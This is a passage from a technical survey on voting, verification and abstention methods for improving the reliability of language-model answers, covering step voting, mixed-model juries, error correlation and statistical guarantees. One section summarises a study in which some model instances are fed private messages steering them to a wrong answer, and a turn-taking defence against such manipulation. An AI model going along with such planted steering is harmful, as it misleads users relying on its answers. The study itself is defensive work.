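The whole task can fail because of a single step on which a wrong candidate tends to get more votes than the correct one. If the correct candidate gets 40% of the votes on average and one wrong candidate gets 60%, voting until one candidate leads by three selects the correct one 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that percentage. Voting on final answers has the same limit, but there the vote only has to be right once, not at every step.

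Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in Checkers Jumping. The puzzle starts with $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row, separated by one empty cell, and the two colors have to trade places by sliding and jumping. The prompt again contained a winning strategy. These are the shares of attempts that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, completed correctly:

| $n$ | Moves | One reply per move | Lead-by-3 voting | LEAD |
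|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting failed within 200 moves on this puzzle, after succeeding for more than a million on the other. o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but from $n=12$ on, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. It usually chose the right move and then wrote out the new row incorrectly. On the hardest moves, it tended to leave out one red checker from a long run of identical letters.

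Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, first samples several replies for the next move and accepts it if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. LEAD keeps only sequences that match the moves already made, and takes a lead-by-3 vote on their choices for the current move. A different starting point can make a hard move easy. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% two moves earlier. For o4-mini, LEAD used four to five times as many tokens as plain step voting. The initial replies can also agree on a wrong move, and on some larger puzzles the researchers had to draw 70 replies to make this less likely.

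They doubt that MAKER's red flags would catch errors of this kind. But a row that has lost a checker is too short, and a program can count the cells without knowing the solution, much as MAKER's format check counts disks. Discarding those replies might make the correct reply the most common. *Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026) provides some evidence for this, using image and video models that draw rough solutions to puzzles. In Sokoban, a game about pushing crates, the same errors recurred across drafts, so voting couldn't correct them. Once a program excluded drafts with illegal pushes, voting solved 84.7% of the levels. Those votes were on whole plans, but the same kind of check could work for single steps.

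### Tasks without given steps

Most problems aren't already divided into steps, so Meyerson and colleagues tried a version of MAKER that finds its own steps for multiplying large numbers. A model proposes several ways to split the problem into two smaller ones, other model calls vote on the proposals, and the system splits the smaller problems the same way. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved all the five-digit multiplications in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is a fairly easy test, because there are well-known ways to split up multiplication.

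When steps are written in ordinary prose, even recognizing that two of them are the same takes work. In *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models with Self-Consistency-Based Hallucination Detection*, Liu and Fang (2025) propose structured self-consistency, which compares the steps of several complete chains. The basic score of a statement is the share of chains that contain it. A second score is the share of chains that derive one given statement from another, and a third measures how much the chains' entire networks of statements overlap. If agreement is low, the system samples more chains.

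The paper reports that 79.1% of the resulting proofs were valid, compared with 67.8% for a plain vote and 62.4% for a single sample. These figures imply a gain of 16.7 points over a single sample, but the paper gives the gain as 8.3%. It also states that 12 samples reduce the chance of a wrong majority to 1% when 30% of samples are wrong, but by its own formula this takes 58 samples. These inconsistencies make the results weak evidence for the method.

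Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, ran a more informative test on seven sets of questions about law, science, medicine, stories and logic. Four models wrote three chains each. Another model broke the chains into steps, noted which steps each one relied on, and helped merge equivalent ones. If a share $\alpha$ of the chains contains a step, its weight is

$$W = \alpha \times \text{(average weight of its best-supported set of premises)}$$

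A stated fact with no premises has weight $\alpha$. If 8 of 12 chains reach a conclusion from premises with an average weight of 0.5, that conclusion has weight 0.33. The system returns the answer with the highest weight.

This method scored 69.4%, against 69.0% for a plain vote over the same chains, and used about four times as many tokens. It corrected 110 wrong votes but overturned 91 correct ones. It was most useful for ties, where it was right 8.6 percentage points more often than a random choice. In one 6–6 split on a tax question, the best-supported argument for the wrong answer relied on a miscalculation that appeared in only two chains. Except in ties, agreement on steps seems to add little to agreement on answers. A step that few chains state isn't necessarily wrong, since sound chains can reach the same answer in different ways.

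When candidate steps almost never match, a system can have a model choose among them instead of counting votes. *VERDICT* (2026) accepts a candidate step only if several verifiers give it high scores and largely agree. If no candidate qualifies, it continues with the best rejected one. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose four or eight possible actions at each turn of a computer task and a second model pick one to run. This raised accuracy by 5–10%, but proposing only two actions made almost no difference. The selecting models solved 82% and 88% of the tasks on their own, compared with 47% and 73% for the proposing models, so some of the gain may come from the selectors' greater skill.

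### Taking turns on a shared chain

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) addresses majorities that are wrong because someone has misled them. Five instances of a model receive the same question, but some also receive a private message recommending a particular wrong answer. If three instances follow the message, they outvote the other two. A rule that uses only the final answers, and treats all voters and answers alike, can't reliably handle both a misled minority and a misled majority, because the answers alone don't show which side of a 3–2 split is right.

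The proposed method has the models take turns writing one chain. Each reads the chain so far, adds up to 100 tokens and hands over to the next, so a sound model can correct a mistake before the others continue. The system writes five chains this way and takes a plurality vote on their answers. The individual steps receive no votes. For Llama-3.3-70B on multiple-choice algebra, the results were:

| Misled models out of five | Plain vote | Taking turns, then voting |
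|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 68.5% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 46.9% |

Across five models and six tests, taking turns added an average of 25.1 points when most of the models were misled and 0.1 points when fewer than half were. When most were misled, it also scored 21.1 points higher than a two-round debate in which the models read each other's complete answers and revised their own.

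A minority can prevail if its turns help more than the majority's turns hurt. Let $R$ be the average progress toward the correct answer from a sound turn and $D$ the average loss from a misled one. With three misled models out of five, the chain improves on average if

$$2R > 3D$$

The researchers measured $R$ and $D$ on 32 algebra questions, using the log-odds of the correct answer against the recommended wrong one. $R$ was 0.352 and $D$ only 0.047, for a net gain of about 0.56 per round. The misled models did little damage because they mostly continued the reasoning already written. An attacker that adapted to each correction might do much more damage, but the experiments used only fixed messages.

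Misled participants can also lead the others into error. When two of five Qwen2.5-Coder-32B instances were misled, taking turns lowered accuracy on the algebra questions from 81.2% to 64.1%, because the other three had to build on the misled instances' text. The method also depends on at least one participant detecting the mistake, which is less likely when the error comes from their shared training.

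## Shared errors, and when to withhold an answer

Agreement is weak evidence if the voters tend to make the same mistake. One safeguard is to use models from different developers. Several studies from 2026 measured how much this helps, and others looked at when a system should withhold an answer.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Researchers can measure shared errors by giving several models questions with known answers and recording a 1 for each mistake and a 0 for each right answer. The correlation between two models' records is near 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same questions. If $\rho$ is the average correlation over all pairs, a panel of $n$ models is equivalent to $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent votes, by the same formula as for repeated attempts at a problem. This number describes how much the panel's average error rate varies by chance,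 so it doesn't predict a majority vote's accuracy.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took their most common label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

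All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would be wrong on about 0.02%. Some of the 29 answers counted as wrong may be defensible, because people often disagree about such sentences. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

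Pairs of models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.39, only slightly lower than the average of about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the overall average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

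Wrong reference labels could explain part of that high figure. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each judge independently errs on 4% of the items. Each judge then appears to be 92% accurate, and the measured correlation is 0.46, even though their actual errors are independent. As judges improve, bad labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

A panel worth more votes isn't always more accurate, either. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five open ones into a panel worth 3.8 votes. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The correlation matters more for judging how certain a result is. In one set of resampled comparisons between two groups of responses, 28% showed a significant difference only when each vote, rather than each question, counted as a separate observation.

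Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The vote over all 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that majority voting doesn't help because the models fail together.

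That conclusion is too strong. The 15 models averaged only 74.6%, so the vote improved on their average by almost ten points, and it beat 11 of the 15. Part of the shortfall probably comes from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones. The researchers also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence that the vote wastes knowledge, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

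### The LLM jury

Nobody knows which model is best for a new kind of question without labeled examples. A more practical comparison is between asking several models once each and asking one model several times. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, made this comparison and got much more favorable results for mixed panels.

Qwen3-235B wrote 12 chains for each problem, and no model checked any steps. Three models from other developers (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then solved each problem once without seeing those chains. The system chose among the answers in the 12 chains by counting how many of the three models had also reached each one, and broke ties by the number of chains that gave each answer.

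Liu compared this jury with a plain vote over the 12 chains, with a single model that scored each chain from 0 to 10, and with four trained verifiers. Two of the verifiers are the PRMs from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues. The other two are AceMath-72B, which gives each chain one overall score, and ThinkPRM-14B, which writes a critique. The figures are percentages of problems answered correctly.

| Method of choosing | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
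|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| One model scoring the chains | 93.2 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| AceMath-72B | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 26.8 |
| LLM jury | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Best possible choice | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

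The 20-point gain over the plain vote on AIME 2024 is six problems out of 30. The gain on OlympiadBench, from 65.4% to 72.6%, is better evidence because that test has 674 problems. On GPQA, the jury's lead over the plain vote isn't statistically significant, and neither is its lead over AceMath-72B on MATH-500. Having one model score the chains gave worse results than the plain vote on five of the seven tests and was no more than 0.1 points better on the other two.

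All the methods chose from the same chains, but only the jury also had three new solutions, some of them from better solvers. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the chains, the plain vote scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, so part of the jury's first gain probably came from having DeepSeek on the panel. With those chains the jury still reached 83.3%, but it gained nothing on AIME 2025 and only 0.6 points on MATH-500. Liu also concedes that a jury doesn't beat its strongest member when the members differ greatly in skill, which is consistent with the results on Colombian law.

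Liu's explanation is that different models share fewer errors. The average error correlation was 0.68 among repeated chains from one model, 0.52 among models from one family and 0.47 among models from different families. Most of the correlation among repeated chains arises because some questions are harder than others, as Bay and Yearick found.

### The chance that everyone agrees on a wrong answer

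Liu also derived a formula for the worst case, in which all $M$ members of a panel give the same wrong answer. Its three inputs are the members' average accuracy $a$, their average error correlation $\rho$, and the shared-mistake rate $s$, which is the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the one wrong answer that the others also tend to give.

The derivation supposes that each question has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean $a$. The larger $\rho$ is, the more the success rates differ between questions. Once the question is fixed, the models err independently. The result is

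$$P(\text{all agree on one wrong answer}) = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

The first factor of the product is $1-a$, the chance that one model is wrong. The next is the chance that a second model is wrong given that the first is, and so on. Multiplying by $s^M$ then gives the chance that all of them give the shared wrong answer.

Take four models with an average accuracy of 70%. With an error correlation of 0.2 and a shared-mistake rate of 0.3, $k$ is 4 and the probability is

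$$0.3^4 \times (0.3 \times 0.44 \times 0.533 \times 0.6) = 0.0081 \times 0.0422 \approx 0.03\%$$

With a correlation of 0.6 and a shared-mistake rate of 0.9, $k$ is 2/3 and it is

$$0.9^4 \times (0.3 \times 0.72 \times 0.825 \times 0.873) = 0.656 \times 0.156 \approx 10\%$$

Individual accuracy is the same in both cases, but the four models are about 300 times as likely to agree on a wrong answer in the second. The higher correlation makes it 3.7 times as likely that all four are wrong. The higher shared-mistake rate makes them 81 times as likely to agree when all four are wrong, so it accounts for most of the increase. The models also agree more often in the second case, on 64% of questions rather than 35%, but 16% of their unanimous answers are wrong, compared with 0.1% in the first.

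Liu measured how often this happened with a panel of Qwen3-235B and the other three models. All four gave the same wrong answer on none of the 60 AIME problems, 0.4% of MATH-500, 1.4% of GSM8K, 3.0% of GPQA, 4.0% of OlympiadBench and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question. The OlympiadBench rate is higher than the rate on GPQA, a science test, although Liu describes the rate on competition mathematics as near zero. Finding no cases among 60 AIME problems is also compatible with a true rate of almost 5%.

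The GPQA figure comes from six questions. In two, the panel was right but the grading program didn't recognize the answer's format. In the other four, the models shared a convention or an assumption. On one chemistry question, all four models gave an enthalpy of 1,900 kJ per mole where the answer key had 11.44 kJ per gram, which is the same quantity in different units. The panel's overall accuracy on GPQA was 37%, far below the 63.5% that Montgomery and colleagues got from a plain vote with a 32-billion-parameter solver. Strict grading may have lowered all of Liu's GPQA scores.

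On MMLU-Pro, the formula above predicts 41% instead of 14.3%, because it assumes a single popular wrong answer. If several wrong answers are popular and attract shares $s_1, s_2, \dots$ of the mistakes, $\sum_j s_j^M$ replaces $s^M$, and the prediction becomes 15.5%. Across the seven tests, the revised formula was off by an average of 0.9 points. Its inputs come from questions with known answers, so a prediction for a new subject requires labeled examples. Liu suggests a few hundred.

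### Trading answers for accuracy

A system can reduce its errors by returning an answer only if that answer's share of the votes is high enough, but it then answers fewer questions. Liu's panel of four illustrates this tradeoff. Each pair of figures in the last two columns gives the answer rate and the accuracy of the returned answers.

| Test | Accuracy if all answered | All four agree | At least three agree |
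|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0%, 99.5% | 94.2%, 98.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4%, 92.5% | 71.8%, 88.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3%, 100% | 50.0%, 100% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1%, 76.9% | 31.3%, 69.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0%, 70.2% | 77.7%, 55.9% |

When the whole panel agreed on an answer to a GPQA question, that answer was wrong 23% of the time (six of 26 questions). The panel agreed on a wrong answer for only 3% of all questions, but that rate can look reassuringly small to someone deciding whether to trust a unanimous answer, because it is also a share of the questions on which the panel disagreed.

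Whether to require unanimity depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On MATH-500, requiring it withholds 11 right answers per 100 questions to avoid four wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does nearly three times as much harm as a right one does good. On MMLU-Pro, it withholds 12 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones, which is worthwhile for almost any purpose.

Disagreement can also be a signal to do more work. Liu tried asking two models first and calling on two others only if the first pair disagreed. On all five tests, this was as accurate as asking all four models. It took an average of 2.2 model calls per question on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GPQA.

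The votes can also come from repeated chains of one model. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, sampled nine chains for each MATH-500 problem. A wrong answer received more votes than the right one on 28.4% of the problems with gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. A wrong answer had at least six of the nine votes on 6.2% and 11.8% of the problems respectively, so a two-thirds threshold would have accepted it.

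Vote share can be a good guide to which answers are right even when most are wrong. Suppose a model answers four questions out of ten correctly, each with a large majority, and its votes on the other six are widely scattered. Its accuracy is 40%, but a threshold on the vote share separates right from wrong perfectly. Liu found a milder gap between accuracy and the reliability of vote shares on AIME 2024. With two to four votes per problem, panels of different models were 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more accurate than repeated chains from the same models, but the probability that a right answer had a higher vote share than a wrong one was 0.10 to 0.13 lower for the mixed panels.

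Liu calls the single-model vote better calibrated, but the measure used assesses only how answers are ranked. Answers with a vote share of 0.9 could rank above those with 0.6 without being right 90% of the time. The test had only 30 problems. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the mixed panels' advantage in accuracy almost disappeared.

*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) shows that withholding answers below a threshold makes the returned answers more accurate only if correct winning answers clear the threshold more often than wrong ones do. The condition for a filter on chains has the same form. If a model's chains agree as strongly on wrong answers as on correct ones, withholding does not improve accuracy.

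Gu and colleagues weight each vote by a quality score for the chain before they apply the threshold. On GSM8K, 90.1% of the answers they returned were right, compared with 82.3% for a plain vote, and they withheld fewer than 5% of the answers. Most of the improvement came from the weights, since the weighted vote scored 87.4% with nothing withheld. If they withheld exactly 5%, the threshold removed 3.2 wrong answers and 1.8 right ones per 100 questions.

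### When every chain agrees

A vote-share threshold can't separate unanimous wrong answers from unanimous right ones, because both have a vote share of 100%. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies this problem in a system that answers medical questions with Qwen3-8B. The system samples eight answers with written reasons, and if they disagree, it retrieves documents and tries again. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the first eight answers were unanimous on 746 questions (59%), and the unanimous answer was wrong on 100 of them. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

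Their remedy, ProbeGuard, checks the reasons behind a unanimous vote. It first takes the concluding claim of each of the eight explanations and uses a language model to estimate how far the claims support one another. The idea is that a model will keep giving the same reason if its answer is right, but a different one each time if it is wrong. This may fail when a mistake has a standard justification, like the shared conventions that Liu found.

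ProbeGuard then searches for evidence against the answer and generates all eight candidate answers again with that evidence as input. Across the datasets, wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and right ones 3.3% to 5.5%. A change is therefore a useful warning that the original answer may be wrong, but most wrong answers don't change.

Wang, Wang and Yang used both signals to set a threshold intended to keep the error rate among returned answers below 15%. The system then answered 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. For every 100 unanimous questions, it withheld about 36 right answers to avoid eight wrong ones. Answering every unanimous question would also have met the 15% limit, since 13.4% of the answers were wrong, but the calibration sample was too small to show this with the required confidence.

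A step verifier could play the same role, with the system requiring both a unanimous vote and passed step checks. The benefit depends on how often the verifier catches wrong answers that survive the vote. On MedQA, 86.6% of unanimous answers were right. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of those right answers. If it catches 75% of the unanimous wrong answers, 96% of the answers that pass both tests are right. If it shares the solver's errors and catches only 20% of them, the figure is 88%, barely better than the vote alone. As in Shu's one-vote contests, the verifier's overall performance is a poor guide to how well it does on these answers.

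### Whether the reasoning helps to predict a wrong answer

In *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, Xu, Diao and colleagues tested directly whether written reasoning adds information to a vote. Their benchmark, R2PE, contains about 38,300 voted answers to questions in mathematics, physics, common sense, fact checking and general knowledge. Each answer comes with the five reasoning chains used in the vote, mostly from GPT-3.5-generation models. The task is to predict which answers are wrong.

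The simplest method flags an answer if fewer than three of the five chains support it. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, where models agree more easily, it flags anything short of unanimity. Xu and colleagues' method averages the level of agreement with a second score that compares the text of the chains. For two chains with sentences $a_i$ and $b_j$, the second score is

$$\min_j \max_i \left[\text{ent}(a_i,b_j)-\text{con}(a_i,b_j)\right]$$

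where a language model estimates the probabilities that $a_i$ supports $b_j$ (ent) and that it contradicts $b_j$ (con). The formula finds the best support for each sentence of the second chain and then takes the worst-supported sentence, so a single contradiction can lower the score. The final score averages this over all pairs of chains.

In one example, GPT-4 was asked for the nationality of an actor in the film *Hostage for a Day*. It answered "American" four times and "Canadian", the correct answer, once. The combined score flags the answer despite the four-to-one vote, because the chains contradict each other about who the actor was.

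Results are F1 scores, which combine the share of wrong answers flagged with the share of flags that are correct. Reading the reasoning raised F1 for every combination of model and dataset, by an average of 5.1 points. The gain was 4.2 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on MATH, but 7.0 and 9.8 on two sets of questions that require combining facts about people, places or works. On these questions, a model's sampled chains can reach the same answer while stating conflicting facts.

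Part of the F1 gain may come from where the researchers set the thresholds, since the vote-only method flagged too few answers. On a measure that covers all thresholds, the improvement averaged about three points. Their study of errors also suggests a modest benefit. For GPT-4 on one of the two fact-combining sets, comparing the reasoning caught 68 wrong answers that the vote had missed but wrongly flagged 53 right ones. In seven of those 53, the chains had reached the right answer by different routes, and in 18 the model that compared the sentences had made a mistake.

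This method checks whether the chains are consistent with each other, not whether any step is valid, so if all five contain the same false statement, nothing contradicts it. A step verifier could in principle catch that statement, provided it doesn't make the same error.

### What the guarantees cover

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but it may not cover whether the answer is right. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) certifies that an answer is the model's most common one. The user chooses the answer to test before sampling, and may then check the votes after every chain and stop at any time. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this repeated checking, because someone who keeps looking will eventually see a misleading lead.

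The test works like a series of bets. In a simple version, the stake starts at 1 and the bet size is 0.5. Each vote for the chosen answer multiplies the stake by 1.5, each vote for its closest rival multiplies it by 0.5, and other votes leave it unchanged. If the chosen answer is no more common than a given rival, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 60 is at most 1/60. For a 5% error limit, CITE requires a stake of 60, which at this bet size takes 11 votes for the chosen answer and none for the rival. The full method averages over several bet sizes. It also has to rule out a more common answer that hasn't appeared yet, which uses the rest of the 5%.

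Ota and colleagues state that this does not certify that the answer is correct. If the model's most common answer is wrong, sampling more chains only makes the certificate easier to get. The same limit applies to the certified self-consistency that Cordero-Encinar and Duncan proposed in 2025, and to any other method that uses only the model's votes.

A guarantee about correctness needs questions with known answers. Gu and colleagues use conformal risk control, which chooses a threshold from $n$ such questions. It takes the lowest threshold that satisfies

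$$\frac{\text{wrong answers returned}+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the error limit. With 999 labeled questions and a limit of 10%, the system may return at most 99 wrong answers. On a new question of the same kind, the chance of returning a wrong answer is then at most 10%, averaged over the possible calibration samples.

That limit applies to all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. A system that answered 20 questions out of 100 and got ten of them wrong would satisfy it, although half of its answers were false. Someone who receives an answer usually wants to know the error rate among returned answers, which is what ProbeGuard's guarantee covers. For each possible threshold, it counts the $n$ calibration answers that would be returned and the $E$ errors among them. It accepts the threshold only if so few errors would be very unlikely with a true error rate of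 $\alpha$:

$$P\left(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha)\le E\right) \le \frac{\delta}{\text{number of thresholds tried}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. Strict error limits require a lot of data. With a single threshold, certifying an error rate below 15% with 95% confidence requires at least 19 returned answers with no errors, and certifying a rate below 1% requires at least 299.

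Dividing by the number of thresholds matters because people usually try several settings and report the best. Li and Long measured the effect of this by using 150 labeled questions to choose the number of chains, the prompt and other settings. The error rate on the remaining questions should have exceeded the upper limit of an ordinary error bar in 5% of random splits, but it did so in up to 22.5%.

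Their own bound holds for whichever of $M$ settings the user picks, and at whatever point the user stops collecting labels. If $\hat{q}$ is the observed error rate on $n$ questions and $q$ the true one, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\hat{q}\ln\frac{\hat{q}}{q}+(1-\hat{q})\ln\frac{1-\hat{q}}{1-q} \;\le\; \frac{\ln M+\ln\left(2\sqrt{n}\,n(n+1)/\delta\right)}{n}$$

The left side grows as the two rates move apart, so the inequality limits how far the true rate can exceed the observed one. For gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K, with 659 labeled questions and four settings, the observed error rate was 3.9% and the bound was 10.9%. The error rate on the held-out test questions was also 3.9%. Trying four settings contributed only 1.4 of the 21.3 in the numerator, and most of the rest comes from allowing stopping at any time.

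All the guarantees about correctness assume that future questions resemble the labeled ones. In the medical results, 13.4% of unanimous answers were wrong on ordinary exam questions, compared with 79% on expert-level questions. An error rate certified on the ordinary questions would therefore badly understate the errors on the expert-level ones. The votes look the same in both cases, so a user would need new labeled questions to notice the difference.
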